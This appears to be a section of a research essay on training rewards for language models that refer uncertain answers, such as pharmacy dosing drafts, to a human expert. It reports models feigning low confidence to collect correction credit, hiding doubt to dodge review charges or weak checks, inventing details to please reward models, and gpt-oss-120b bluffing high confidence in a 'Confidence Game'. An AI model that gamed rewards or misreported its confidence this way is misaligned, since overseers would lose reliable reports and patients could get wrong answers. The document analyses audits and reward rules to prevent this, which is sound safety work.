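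In the last training step under Brier-2, the model gave up on some questions but not others. It answered one question eight times with the same company name and a confidence of 60 or 70. On another, it gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 in six of eight attempts, and offered a guess in the other two, with confidences of 60 and 70. On a third, it gave up in all eight attempts. The researchers picked these examples by hand to illustrate the behaviour, so they don't show how common it was.

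Standard measures of calibration improved as accuracy fell sharply. Across all of HotpotQA-Modified, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 2.4 percentage points under Log-1 and 6.4 under Brier-1. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time under Log-1, compared with 75% under Brier-1. A developer who compared the two models on calibration alone would have picked the Log-1 model, which answered 9.5% of questions correctly, over the Brier-1 model, which answered 41.7% correctly.

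The effect varied widely between models and datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 reached 42.4% accuracy under the correctness reward but less than 0.1% under both Brier-2 and Log-1. On the same problems, Qwen 3 reached 69.1% under Brier-2 and 78.7% under Log-1. On BigMath, another mathematics set, Brier-2 made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5. Gemma lost accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified under Brier-2 but not under Log-1, although Log-1 is in theory the more hackable of the two. When a reward fails best effort, a model can earn more reward by giving up, but a particular training run won't necessarily lead it to do so.

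Accuracy was much worse when the model was rewarded only for its confidence report, falling to 1% or less in every setting tested with either a Brier or a logarithmic score. A plain Brier score has V(p) = −p(1 − p), which is as high when the model is certain to be wrong as when it is certain to be right. Reducing the weight of the confidence term raised accuracy. When the logarithmic term had about a fifth of its weight in Log-1, Qwen 2.5 answered 41.9% of HotpotQA-Modified questions correctly, compared with 42.0% under the correctness reward.

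### Best effort when an expert pays for doubt

None of these runs included an expert, so applying best effort to review is an inference. With the independent expert, a referred draft receives a flat reward, αq − c, whatever its quality. A released draft receives R(p), minus any deduction for effort. Best effort fails whenever the flat reward exceeds what an honest effort would receive.

In the pharmacy, with full credit for corrected answers and no penalty for review, an honest model would earn 0.95 on every case with p below 0.70. At the threshold, its expected reward would drop to 0.70, and it would not return to 0.95 until p reached 0.95. A model that raised its p on a case from below 0.70 to somewhere between 0.70 and 0.95 would therefore lose reward, even before counting the effort. The pharmacy could remove the drop by raising the threshold to 0.95, but the expert would then have to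 review nearly every case.

Unlike Brier-2 and Log-1, output credit also breaks proper scoring. Under Brier-2 and Log-1, a model with a good answer loses reward by understating its confidence, so it has to spoil the answer as well, while under output credit it only has to understate its confidence. It also gets a reward of 0.95 out of a possible 1 for referring a case to the independent expert, compared with 0 for giving up under Brier-2 and Log-1. The incentive to report low confidence is therefore probably at least as strong with an expert as in these experiments.

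Tan and colleagues come closest to referral with a construction for abstention. Starting from a safe scheme, they subtract f(t) from the reward for a right answer and g(t) from the reward for a wrong one, where t is a chosen threshold. The honest reward then falls as p rises towards t and rises again beyond it. For Brier-1 it becomes (p − t)². With t = 0.25, a model that gives up and reports 0 earns 0.0625, while a model with a 40% chance of being right earns only 0.0225 from an honest attempt. An honest attempt earns more than giving up only when p exceeds 0.5, twice the chosen threshold. The pharmacy has the same mismatch: it refers drafts below 0.70, but its payments favour referral up to 0.95.

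### Changing the price of "I don't know"

Experiments on abstention show that a fixed reward can strongly change a model's behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two models +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a reward b, which they varied, for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, p, is above (1 + b)/2. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option medical entrance exam questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers before the slash and the percentage of abstentions after it.

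| Reward for abstaining | Break-even p | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, answering broke even at a 25% chance of being right, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, both models abstained more often, and the smaller model's abstention rate rose much faster. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but sampling error can't explain a rise from 0% to 100%.

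The reward for abstaining matters only if the model sometimes abstains during training. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on mathematics problems with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. It almost never said "I don't know" before training and never did afterwards, when 66.0% of its answers were right. A second version first learned from examples to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. With the same reward, it abstained on 81.2% of problems and got 8.6% right. A similar first stage on the medical questions had little lasting effect, and abstention was between 4% and 8% at every reward tested.

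Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the abstention reward at 0 and varied the penalty for errors instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 to 5, the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, and wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training, then fell back to 10%, so the model could evidently still solve them.

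*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the required accuracy in a single model's prompt and bases the penalty for a wrong answer on that target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Under an earlier method, changing the target had almost no effect. He and colleagues trace much of that failure to the usual division by the group's standard deviation, which erases the size of the gap between rewards when a group contains only two different ones.

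The same arithmetic could magnify a small incentive to feign low confidence. Suppose four of eight attempts report low confidence and receive a reward of 1 after correction, while the other four release right answers and receive 0.9 after the effort penalty. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the released answers had received 0.

### Telling feigned doubt from real doubt

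An honest model should also abstain more when abstaining earns more reward, so more abstention alone is not a sign of feigning. The test is whether the model could have beaten the break-even chance on the questions it declined.

Qwen's results at a reward of 0.3 are consistent with real uncertainty. Compared with the untrained model without an abstention option, it gave about 20 percentage points fewer right answers and 22 points fewer wrong ones. If those are the questions it declined, it would have got about 47% of them right, below the break-even of 65%. Granite's results are harder to explain by uncertainty. Before training it got 46.8% right, and if it guessed blindly on the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer roughly 29% of them all without guessing. After training it declined those too.

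Another possible test is to ask again. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave a puzzle back to the same model after it abstained, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so the model could evidently solve many of the puzzles it had declined. But a new attempt may follow a better line of reasoning, and the model may have been right to abstain if its earlier attempt was failing. To tell whether the abstentions were justified, an experimenter could require an answer on each attempt and count how often it is right.

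A model can also report low confidence by mistake. In some of Tan and colleagues' discarded runs, average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps. In one example, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then reported 10 out of 100. It had probably misread the scale as 0 to 10, and the problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. In a review system with output credit, every such report would have brought in the expert, and the reward could have reinforced the error.

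The pharmacy could detect some feigned low confidence from its own records. If the pharmacist finds that 90% of the drafts with a reported confidence of 40% were already right, the reports are too low, though the cause could be ordinary miscalibration rather than feigning. If 40% were right, the reports are calibrated, but the model may have stopped working on cases it could solve. To find out, the pharmacy would have to compare its drafts with those of a model trained without credit for corrections.

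## When a review charge teaches the model to hide doubt

A review charge discourages the model from feigning uncertainty by making referral less attractive. In the running example, a charge slightly above 0.15 would do this without much harm, as long as released answers are rewarded based on accurate checks. On the hard case, the model would still earn about 0.80 for a referral and only 0.30 for releasing its draft.

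The pharmacist doesn't see released answers, though. If the reward depends instead on an automatic checker, a second language model or the absence of a complaint from the nurse, a wrong answer will sometimes get the same reward as a right one. The false-pass rate, s, is the chance that a wrong answer does.

Developers can back up the weak check with audits, in which the expert examines a random sample of released answers. Let a now stand for the share of released answers that the expert audits, and F for the penalty when an audit finds an error. The release value, which is the average reward for a released draft, is then

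R(p) = p + (1 − p)[(1 − a)s − aF].

The first term covers right drafts, which earn 1 whether or not the expert audits them. The second covers wrong drafts, which occur with probability 1 − p. A wrong draft goes unaudited with probability 1 − a, and then earns 1 if it passes the weak check, which happens with probability s. With probability a, the expert audits it and finds the error, and the model loses F. The formula assumes that audits never misjudge an answer. With no audits and s = 0, it reduces to R(p) = p, the value in the examples so far.

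Hiding doubt pays when

R(p) > αq − c.

The charge c appears only on the right-hand side. It lowers the reward for every referral, including those the pharmacy needs, so a higher charge always strengthens the model's incentive to hide doubt. The table shows how high the charge can go in the hard case (p = 0.3), with full credit and no audits, before hiding doubt earns more reward than referring.

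| False-pass rate s | Release value R(0.3) | Hiding pays if the charge exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

At s = 0.9, a charge of 0.08 reduces the value of a referral to 0.87, so the model gains 0.06 by reporting high confidence and releasing the draft. The nurse then receives an answer that is wrong 70% of the time, compared with 5% for the pharmacist's version.

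False passes also weaken the incentive to work. On a solvable case, a careful draft earns 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 when released, while a careless one earns 0.93. A model facing this check would do best by skipping the work and claiming to be sure.

### What a weak check rewards

Some reward models can't verify facts at all, so a false-pass rate of 0.9 is less extreme than it may look. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two such reward models, then asked them about some 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. One reward model scored invented specifics above honest uncertainty. Models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against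 that one invented details in only 17% and 30% of answers, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

The first result had little room to show an increase, so the contrast between the two reward models is the better evidence. The experiment had no referrals or confidence reports, but the same kind of training pushed models towards false assurance or evasion, depending on what the check rewarded. The experiment also suggests that s won't stay fixed, because training can move a model towards the kinds of wrong answer that pass most often.

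Adding a proper score for the confidence report can make matters worse if the weak check also supplies the outcome used for scoring. At s = 0.9, a released draft on the hard case passes 93% of the time, so a report of 0.93 gets the highest average Brier reward, about 0.935. If the model refers the draft, the pharmacist's verdict supplies the outcome, and the honest report of 0.3 averages 0.79. The score therefore adds about 0.145 to the advantage of hiding doubt and trains the model to predict the check's result.

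Accurate outcomes would not remove the problem entirely. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a proper score for its report and a fixed benefit whenever the report wins approval to act. Any approval rule that separates good cases from bad ones sharply enough to be useful gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. But the exaggeration is predictable, so a higher approval threshold can compensate for it.

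Suppose that release is worth 0.06 more to the model than referral on every draft, and the pharmacy wants to release drafts with p of at least 0.70. Under the Brier reward, a model whose draft has p = 0.70 loses (r − 0.70)² by reporting r. This loss reaches 0.06 at r = 0.945, so the pharmacy can set its release threshold there. The model will exaggerate its reports on drafts with p between 0.70 and 0.945 to get them released, but below 0.70 it would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from release. The system therefore sorts the drafts correctly, even though the reports are no longer honest. To get honest reports, the developers would have to charge the model for each release, rather than for each review, exactly what it gains from that release.

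### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study a model that gains from being used, first as a mathematical game and then with a language model as the player. In each of two rounds, a user has a task worth 1 if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort valued at 0.50, or pay an agent a fee of 0.10 to do it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. These values are the ones used in the experiment.

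The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. It knows which kind it has and reports high or low confidence. The user sees only the report, and she learns whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or not (20% are easy). She benefits from delegating when she puts the chance of success above 60%, so she would hand over easy tasks and keep hard ones if she could tell them apart.

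Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user expected every report to be true, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after reporting high confidence. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation, at least when the user delegates only after high reports. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. If one failure would end her trust, the agent still claims high confidence on every task when it puts more than 46% of its weight on the present round, but a more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. If she would not trust the agent even after a success, it bluffs every time when the present fee matters more to it than the next one, and some of the time otherwise.

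Under-reporting, or claiming low confidence on an easy task, benefits the agent only if the user takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest agents always report easy tasks as easy, so the user can reason this way only if she believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. Whenever under-reporting occurs in equilibrium, the agent also claims high confidence on some hard tasks.

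Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They stated the true chance of success in the prompt, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain a false report. They also told the model that it was strategic and capable and should maximise its payoff. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On easy tasks it did so 98% of the time, so it almost never under-reported.

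In theory, some of those combinations call for bluffing on every hard task, but the model bluffed on only about 72% of those tasks. It underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure. The rate of false high reports also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% (the headline figure) to 86% across five versions.

The same model then answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once in the game, without being told its chance of success. The game raised its average confidence from 82.2% to 85.8% and lowered its accuracy from 72.6% to 66.5%, doubling the gap between them to 19.2 points. Arghal and colleagues couldn't determine why accuracy fell. The model's reported confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in confidence between the two fell from 28.5 points to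 13.9. Among answers reported with at least 90% confidence, 86.8% were right when the model answered plainly and 74.0% were right in the game.

Arghal and colleagues measure the harm done by false reports by comparing a user who takes them at face value with one who has an honest agent. The false reports eliminate 68% of what the second user gains over doing every task herself. About 71% of that loss is lost information, which even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed couldn't recover. She could avoid the other 29%, which comes from believing the reports. The researchers calculated these figures for an idealised user over two rounds, assuming that a strategic agent always bluffs in the second. But a pharmacy that discovered its model was hiding doubt would face a similar difficulty, because if it stopped trusting reports of high confidence, it would have to review good drafts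 along with bad ones.

### From a fee to a review charge

Subtracting 0.08 from the model's reward for each referral changes the difference in reward between referral and release by the same amount as adding 0.08 for each release. The two are identical under group-relative updates, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. A review charge therefore acts as a reward to the model for being used, like the one in the Confidence Game.

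The agent in the game has a stronger reason to bluff than the pharmacy's model, because its fee doesn't depend on being right and it earns nothing when the user does the task. Only its reputation restrains it, since the user can't change its rewards. The pharmacy's developers can add penalties and audits, or reduce the review charge. But the user in the game sees the result of every task she delegates. Without audits, the pharmacy examines only the drafts it doesn't release, so it may never discover the model's hidden doubt.

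The experiment also prompted an already trained model and told it to be strategic. It shows that a capable model can work out that exaggerating is to its advantage, and will often exaggerate as a result. It doesn't measure how a review charge would affect a model during training, when the algorithm reinforces whichever reports received more reward, even if the model doesn't reason this way.

Prompted models can also err in the opposite direction. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models asked for help even when this was certain to lower their score. The prompts stated an expert's accuracy and the charge for consulting the expert, which applied even if the expert was wrong. Consulting was therefore worth the expert's accuracy minus the charge, just as a referral is worth q − c under full credit. A prompted model's reaction to a stated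 charge is thus a poor guide to the effect of training with one.

### How many audits restore honesty

Audits lower the release value of a doubtful draft much more than that of a good one. For the hard case with s = 0.9 and F = 1,

R(0.3) = 0.3 + 0.7[0.9(1 − a) − a] = 0.93 − 1.33a.

With a charge of 0.08, a referral earns 0.87. Hiding stops paying once 1.33a reaches 0.06, which means auditing about 4.5% of released answers. These audits also restore the incentive to work on solvable cases, where a careful draft now earns about 0.88 when released and a careless one 0.87. In general, the audit rate has to be at least

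a = [p + (1 − p)s − (αq − c)] / [(1 − p)(s + F)].

The numerator is what the model gains by hiding doubt when there are no audits. The denominator is the chance that the draft is wrong, multiplied by the model's average loss when an audit finds the error. The required audit rate changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| No penalty beyond the lost reward (F = 0) | 9.5% |
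| Review charge of 0.15 | 9.8% |
| Draft with p = 0.69 | 17% |
| Half credit for corrected answers (α = 0.5) | 40% |

Half credit requires more audits because it makes an honest referral worth only 0.395, which leaves the model much more to gain from hiding doubt. Drafts just below the pharmacy's threshold of 0.70 also need more audits because they are right more often, so each audit is less likely to find an error. A better checker would help too. If the developers cut its false-pass rate from 0.90 to 0.81, the original hard case would need no audits.

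Strategic classification, the study of how people respond when an algorithm makes decisions about them, has a similar condition. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that, in its basic model, faking stops when the chance of detection times the loss on detection is at least the gain from faking. In the paper's example, an applicant loses 0.2 by faking a statement of assets, or 0.6 by earning a credential, and loses a further 2 if the faking is detected. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss from faking is 0.3, so faking is the better choice. At 40% the expected loss rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

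They also show that tolerating some faking can be best. When people differ in how much they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only those with the most to lose, because deterring everyone isn't worthwhile unless audits cost almost nothing. The pharmacy might likewise accept some hidden doubt at p = 0.69, where the draft is wrong 31% of the time, and set its audit rate for the cases where the draft is wrong 70% of the time. If audits can misjudge honest answers, auditing more than is needed to deter faking only increases the number of people wrongly penalised.

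### Thresholds, quotas and predictable audits

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, ask how an agency should allocate a fixed number of audits. If everyone above a score threshold receives a benefit, the best policy is to audit all suspicious claims with equal probability. A claim is suspicious if the person making it might belong below the threshold. They assume people can change their lies without penalty, so if some suspicious claims were less likely to be audited, liars would switch to those. A pharmacy that audited only reports between 70 and 80 could expect a model to start reporting 95, unless the report was also scored in a way that penalized this.

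For a benefit worth 1, the gain from lying is 1 minus the product of (1 + F) and the chance of an audit. With F = 1, the agency would have to audit half of all suspicious claims to remove that gain. The pharmacy needs an audit rate of only 4.5%. Its model earns 0.87 for an honest referral and gains 0.06 more by hiding doubt, whereas an honest applicant below the threshold gets nothing.

The problem is harder when the agency gives a fixed number of benefits, k, to the highest scorers. Each person's chance then depends on everyone else's claims, and finding the best audit policy is computationally intractable in general. Auditing the winners at random comes close to the best policy, and it makes honesty the best choice if (1 + F) times the number of audits is at least k. A pharmacy would have this kind of quota if it referred its 50 least confident drafts each day, whatever their scores. A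 model could then keep a draft from being referred by sounding more confident about it than about others.

A fixed number of audits also becomes less effective as the model hides doubt more often. Nine audits a day cover 4.5% of 200 released answers. If the model begins to release another 100 hard cases, the same nine audits cover only 3%, which is too low to deter hiding. The pharmacy would do better to audit a fixed percentage of released answers, so that the number of audits grows with the number of releases.

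In the formula, a severe penalty can replace most of the audits. With F = 50, the required audit rate falls from 4.5% to 0.17%, or about one released answer in 600. Wang and colleagues tested fewer audits with larger penalties in training. Their audits replaced a response's score with that of two stronger reward models and penalized the response if its original score had been much too high. They kept the product of the audit rate and the penalty size constant. With 2% audits and large penalties, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. With 20% audits and small penalties, they preferred them 71.4% of the time. Part of the reason may be that a rare, very large penalty lets a few samples dominate an update. The models had only one to two billion parameters, but the result is a good reason not to rely on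 one audit in 600.

Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked a response whenever two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount. Per audit, these worked about as well as random ones. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the cut-off, as would happen if the model were learning to avoid it, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

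### The expert's time

Audits take up the expert time that referral was meant to save, so a busy pharmacy might reasonably object if it needed many of them. Suppose that of every 1,000 questions, 200 are hard and 800 are solvable. An honest model refers the 200 and releases its answers to the rest. Auditing 4.5% of the released answers adds 36 reviews, for a total of 236. Without audits, a model that followed its payoffs would release a careless draft on every question, and about 700 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong, compared with about 90 with audits.

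The 36 audits also put less pressure on the queue than 36 referrals would, because the nurse already has the answer and the pharmacist can check it in a quiet hour. By then, though, an error may already have affected a patient.

The objection is much stronger if corrected answers earn half credit, because the pharmacy would need about 320 audits, more than the number of referrals. It would do better to reduce the charge or improve the automatic check. At s = 0.9 and full credit, a charge of 0.02 would require no audits on the hard case, but a charge that small may not prevent the model from feigning uncertainty.

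Even a small audit programme can be hard to sustain once it works. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that earns a reward for finding misbehaviour but loses some reward for each audit. When the solver behaves well, audits find little, so the auditor does fewer and the solver can again gain by misbehaving. In the basic model, the two never settle into a stable state in which the solver behaves and nobody audits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both sets of rewards during training. On programming problems, this cut hallucinations by as much as 52% compared with their best baselines.

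A pharmacy manager would also be tempted to cut back on audits after a few months in which they found hardly any hidden doubt. But if the model is still training on the pharmacy's cases, the audit rate has to stay up, because the audits may be why the model rarely hides doubt.

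## Paying the draft as if no one had corrected it

Audits and review charges change a model's reward for releasing or referring a draft, but under output credit the expert's correction still counts towards that reward. Draft credit excludes the correction, so the model gets no reward for its wrong draft in the dosing question.

The system stores the draft and the confidence report before the pharmacist opens the case, so that later edits can't overwrite them. The pharmacist records whether the draft was right before writing any correction. The training program then gives the draft a reward of 1 if the pharmacist judged it right and 0 if wrong. It separately credits the decision to refer, using a proper score for the confidence report and any review charge.

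With no review charge and accurate checking of released answers, a draft earns p on average whether the system refers it or releases it, so the proper score alone determines which report earns the most. In the solvable case, careful work earns 0.8 after subtracting effort, wherever the draft goes, and careless work earns 0.3. The model gains nothing by feigning uncertainty or skipping the work.

Two experiments support crediting the request for help separately, although neither involves an expert who corrects finished drafts. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train a second network to predict which questions a model can answer from memory and which need an outside tool, and use its predictions to assign credit within each attempt. On questions it could answer from memory, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way used tools 53% less often than one trained with Search-R1,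 an earlier method that rewards only the final outcome, and was 9.8 points more accurate. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a reward for each question put to a human made agents ask fewer needless questions and miss fewer necessary ones. An agent trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks.

### Difference rewards

Comparing an outcome with a counterfactual one is a much older idea than language models. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, wanted to reward large groups of learning programs that worked towards a single goal. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they define the "wonderful life utility" of an agent as

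G(z) − G(z with the agent's part fixed at a default),

where z is everything the group does and G is the score of the whole system. If the default amounts to doing nothing, the agent earns the difference its presence made. The name comes from the Frank Capra film.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) gives the general form as G minus any term that doesn't depend on the agent's own move. Researchers now usually call these difference rewards. If the others' moves are fixed, an agent can raise its reward only by raising G. Giving every agent G itself also has this property, but in a large group each agent's effect is hard to detect amid the noise. Wolpert and Tumer compare this with stock options, which work better in small companies because employees there can see how their work affects the share price.

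Draft credit resembles a difference reward, but a difference reward subtracts what the expert would have achieved without the model. Suppose the independent expert would be right 95% of the time. Subtracting 0.95 from every reward in the running example lowers a careless referral from 0.95 to 0 and a careful release from 0.8 to −0.15, so the careless referral still earns 0.15 more. Each unit of draft accuracy still adds only 1 − ρ − δ to the reward for a referral.

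Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove the general result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average training update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the agent's own output. Subtracting it can therefore help only by reducing noise. Nine agents trained on school mathematics problems learned faster with such a baseline subtracted than with a shared reward, and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found no clear difference.

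Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models in which one writes out reasoning and the other answers. They credited the first model with the pair's result minus what the second achieved alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four base models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's score fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on a set of competition problems. Li and colleagues present the method as a remedy for free-riding, but by their own theorem the average update is the same as under a shared reward, so any benefit should come from lower noise or from their further processing of the signal.

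Draft credit scores the model's answer as it stood before the expert's correction, so training aims for right drafts rather than right final answers. This restores the incentive to write a good draft but gives up the gains from letting the model specialise in the cases its expert handles badly. The counterfactual is unusually easy to evaluate here, because the uncorrected answer already exists and an expert has just read it. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, notes that difference rewards otherwise require developers to run the environment again or approximate the missing outcome with a model.

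A developer might also consider rewarding the model for right answers it releases and giving it nothing for drafts it refers. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a similar rule for systems in which a router picks one of several agents' answers and only the chosen agent gets the reward. If two agents are both right and the router picks the first 80% of the time, the first agent earns 0.8 on average for being chosen, even though it adds nothing to the result. On the hard case, the pharmacy's model would earn 0.3 on average for releasing its draft and 0 for referring it, although releasing it cuts the chance of a right final answer from 0.95 to 0.3.

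### Scoring the answers a classifier holds back

The closest formal counterpart of draft credit comes from work on evaluating classifiers that may abstain. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define a classifier's counterfactual score as

ψ = E[S],

where S is the score its prediction would get on a given input, whether or not it reveals the prediction. In words, ψ is the classifier's expected score if it had not been allowed to abstain. A hospital might want to know this about a diagnostic tool that passes difficult scans to a radiologist, because it may have to fall back on the tool's own answer when the radiologist is also unsure.

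An evaluator who can't see the hidden predictions needs two conditions to estimate ψ. The first is that scores are "missing at random", meaning that once the input is known, the decision to abstain carries no further information about the score. This holds if the evaluation data was not used in training, because the classifier then has no access to the correct labels. The second condition, positivity, requires every input to have at least a small chance of getting a visible prediction.

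Under these conditions, the evaluator can predict the missing scores from the visible ones, then correct the estimate by giving extra weight to visible predictions on inputs where the classifier usually abstains. Choe and colleagues tested this on simulated data with intervals designed to miss the true value 5% of the time. The corrected intervals missed it at that rate, but intervals built with the same learning method and no correction missed it 91% of the time.

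A fixed referral threshold violates positivity. If the pharmacy referred every draft with a confidence report below 70 and then discarded it, the pharmacy could not learn how good those drafts were from any amount of data on released answers. A model that wrote nonsense on every referred case would look the same as one that wrote careful drafts. Storing the drafts removes the problem. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors who keep such predictions secret to reveal an agreed share of them. If a model refers cases before writing an answer, to save computing time, its developers could make it answer a random few of them anyway.

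An earlier measure, "classification quality", ranks classifiers in nearly the opposite way. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, define it as the share of cases in which the system either releases a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Choe and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two classifiers that are both perfect on half of the inputs. On the other half, both abstain 80% of the time, but classifier A would be right on 80% of those inputs and classifier B on only 60%.

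| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Classification quality | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Classifier B gets the higher classification quality because its hidden predictions are worse. Condessa and colleagues designed the measure to compare rejection rules for a given classifier. It is reasonable for that purpose, since the classifier's errors are fixed and a good rule catches them. But it would be a very bad training reward. A referred draft would earn 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, so the model could earn 1 on every question by writing an answer that was sure to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it, while honest, careful work on the solvable case would earn only 0.8.

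To evaluate a classifier and an expert together, Choe and colleagues suggest giving each deferred case the expert's score minus the classifier's. This again rewards improvement, so as a training reward it would also favour bad drafts.

The word "counterfactual" has another use in the literature on human oversight. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a system that consults a human on a tiny random share of its decisions, perhaps 0.001%. On every decision, it acts on a prediction of what the human would say if consulted. That prediction substitutes for an absent human and guides the system's actions, whereas draft credit applies when the expert is present and affects only the reward. Christiano's system also has less opportunity to feign uncertainty, because it consults the human at random, regardless of any doubt it reports.

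### Why draft credit alone makes hiding worse

Under draft credit, a referred draft faces the expert's judgment while a released one faces only the weaker check. A wrong draft earns nothing if the system refers it, but it earns the false-pass rate s on average if the system releases it. With the review charge c, and no audits, releasing a draft is worth

(1 − p)s + c

more than referring it. This is never negative, so referral can at best tie with release. The gap is also largest for the worst drafts.

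With s = 0.6 and c = 0.05, releasing the draft on the hard case earns 0.72 and referral earns 0.25. Under full output credit, referral would earn 0.90, because the model would get credit for the expert's correction. A developer who switched from output credit to draft credit and changed nothing else would therefore go from rewarding the model for feigning uncertainty to rewarding it for hiding uncertainty. Audits could remove the advantage of releasing the draft, but with a penalty of 1 for each error found, the pharmacy would have to audit 42% of released answers.

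### A bonus for flagged errors

A cheaper repair is to pay a bonus b whenever the model refers a draft and the expert finds it wrong. Referral then earns

p + (1 − p)b − c,

which is more than release earns when

b > s + c/(1 − p).

The s in this condition offsets the reward that the wrong draft could have earned by passing the check. The other term offsets the review charge, which the model loses on every referral but can recover only when the draft is wrong. In the hard case, b must exceed 0.6 + 0.05/0.7, or about 0.67.

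Too large a bonus encourages feigning. On the solvable case, a careful draft earns 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.86 when released. A careless draft has p = 0.3, the same as a draft on the hard case, so it earns 0.25 + 0.7b when referred. That exceeds 0.86 when b is above about 0.87. To prevent both hiding and feigning, referring a draft with p = 0.3 must earn between 0.72 and 0.86.

| Rule | Reward for referring at p = 0.3 | Behaviour that pays |
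|---|---|---|
| Full output credit | 0.90 | Feigning on the solvable case |
| Draft credit, no bonus | 0.25 | Hiding on the hard case |
| Draft credit, b = 0.60 | 0.67 | Hiding on the hard case |
| Draft credit, b = 0.75 | 0.775 | Honest reports and careful work |
| Draft credit, b = 0.90 | 0.88 | Feigning on the solvable case |

The bonus also determines which drafts the model gains by referring. For b above s, the condition rearranges to p < 1 − c/(b − s). With b at about 0.77, the cutoff is 0.70, the same as the pharmacy's own threshold, so the model gains nothing by moving a finished draft across it in either direction. The charge is still useful because without it, with any bonus above s, the model would gain by referring every draft that had some chance of being wrong.

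The range of workable bonuses narrows as the check gets worse and disappears when s reaches about 0.83. A careless released draft then earns as much as a careful one, and no referral bonus can fix that. With s = 0.9, the pharmacy would first have to improve the check or add audits. If it audited 10% of released answers with a penalty of 1, a bonus between about 0.78 and 0.89 would work.

The developers need an estimate of s to choose b. Audits provide one slowly, because most released answers should be right and only the wrong ones are informative. If the check is automatic, the developers can also run it on the referred drafts that experts marked wrong and count how many pass. That estimate may be too low, since errors in low-confidence drafts could be easier to catch than errors in high-confidence ones.

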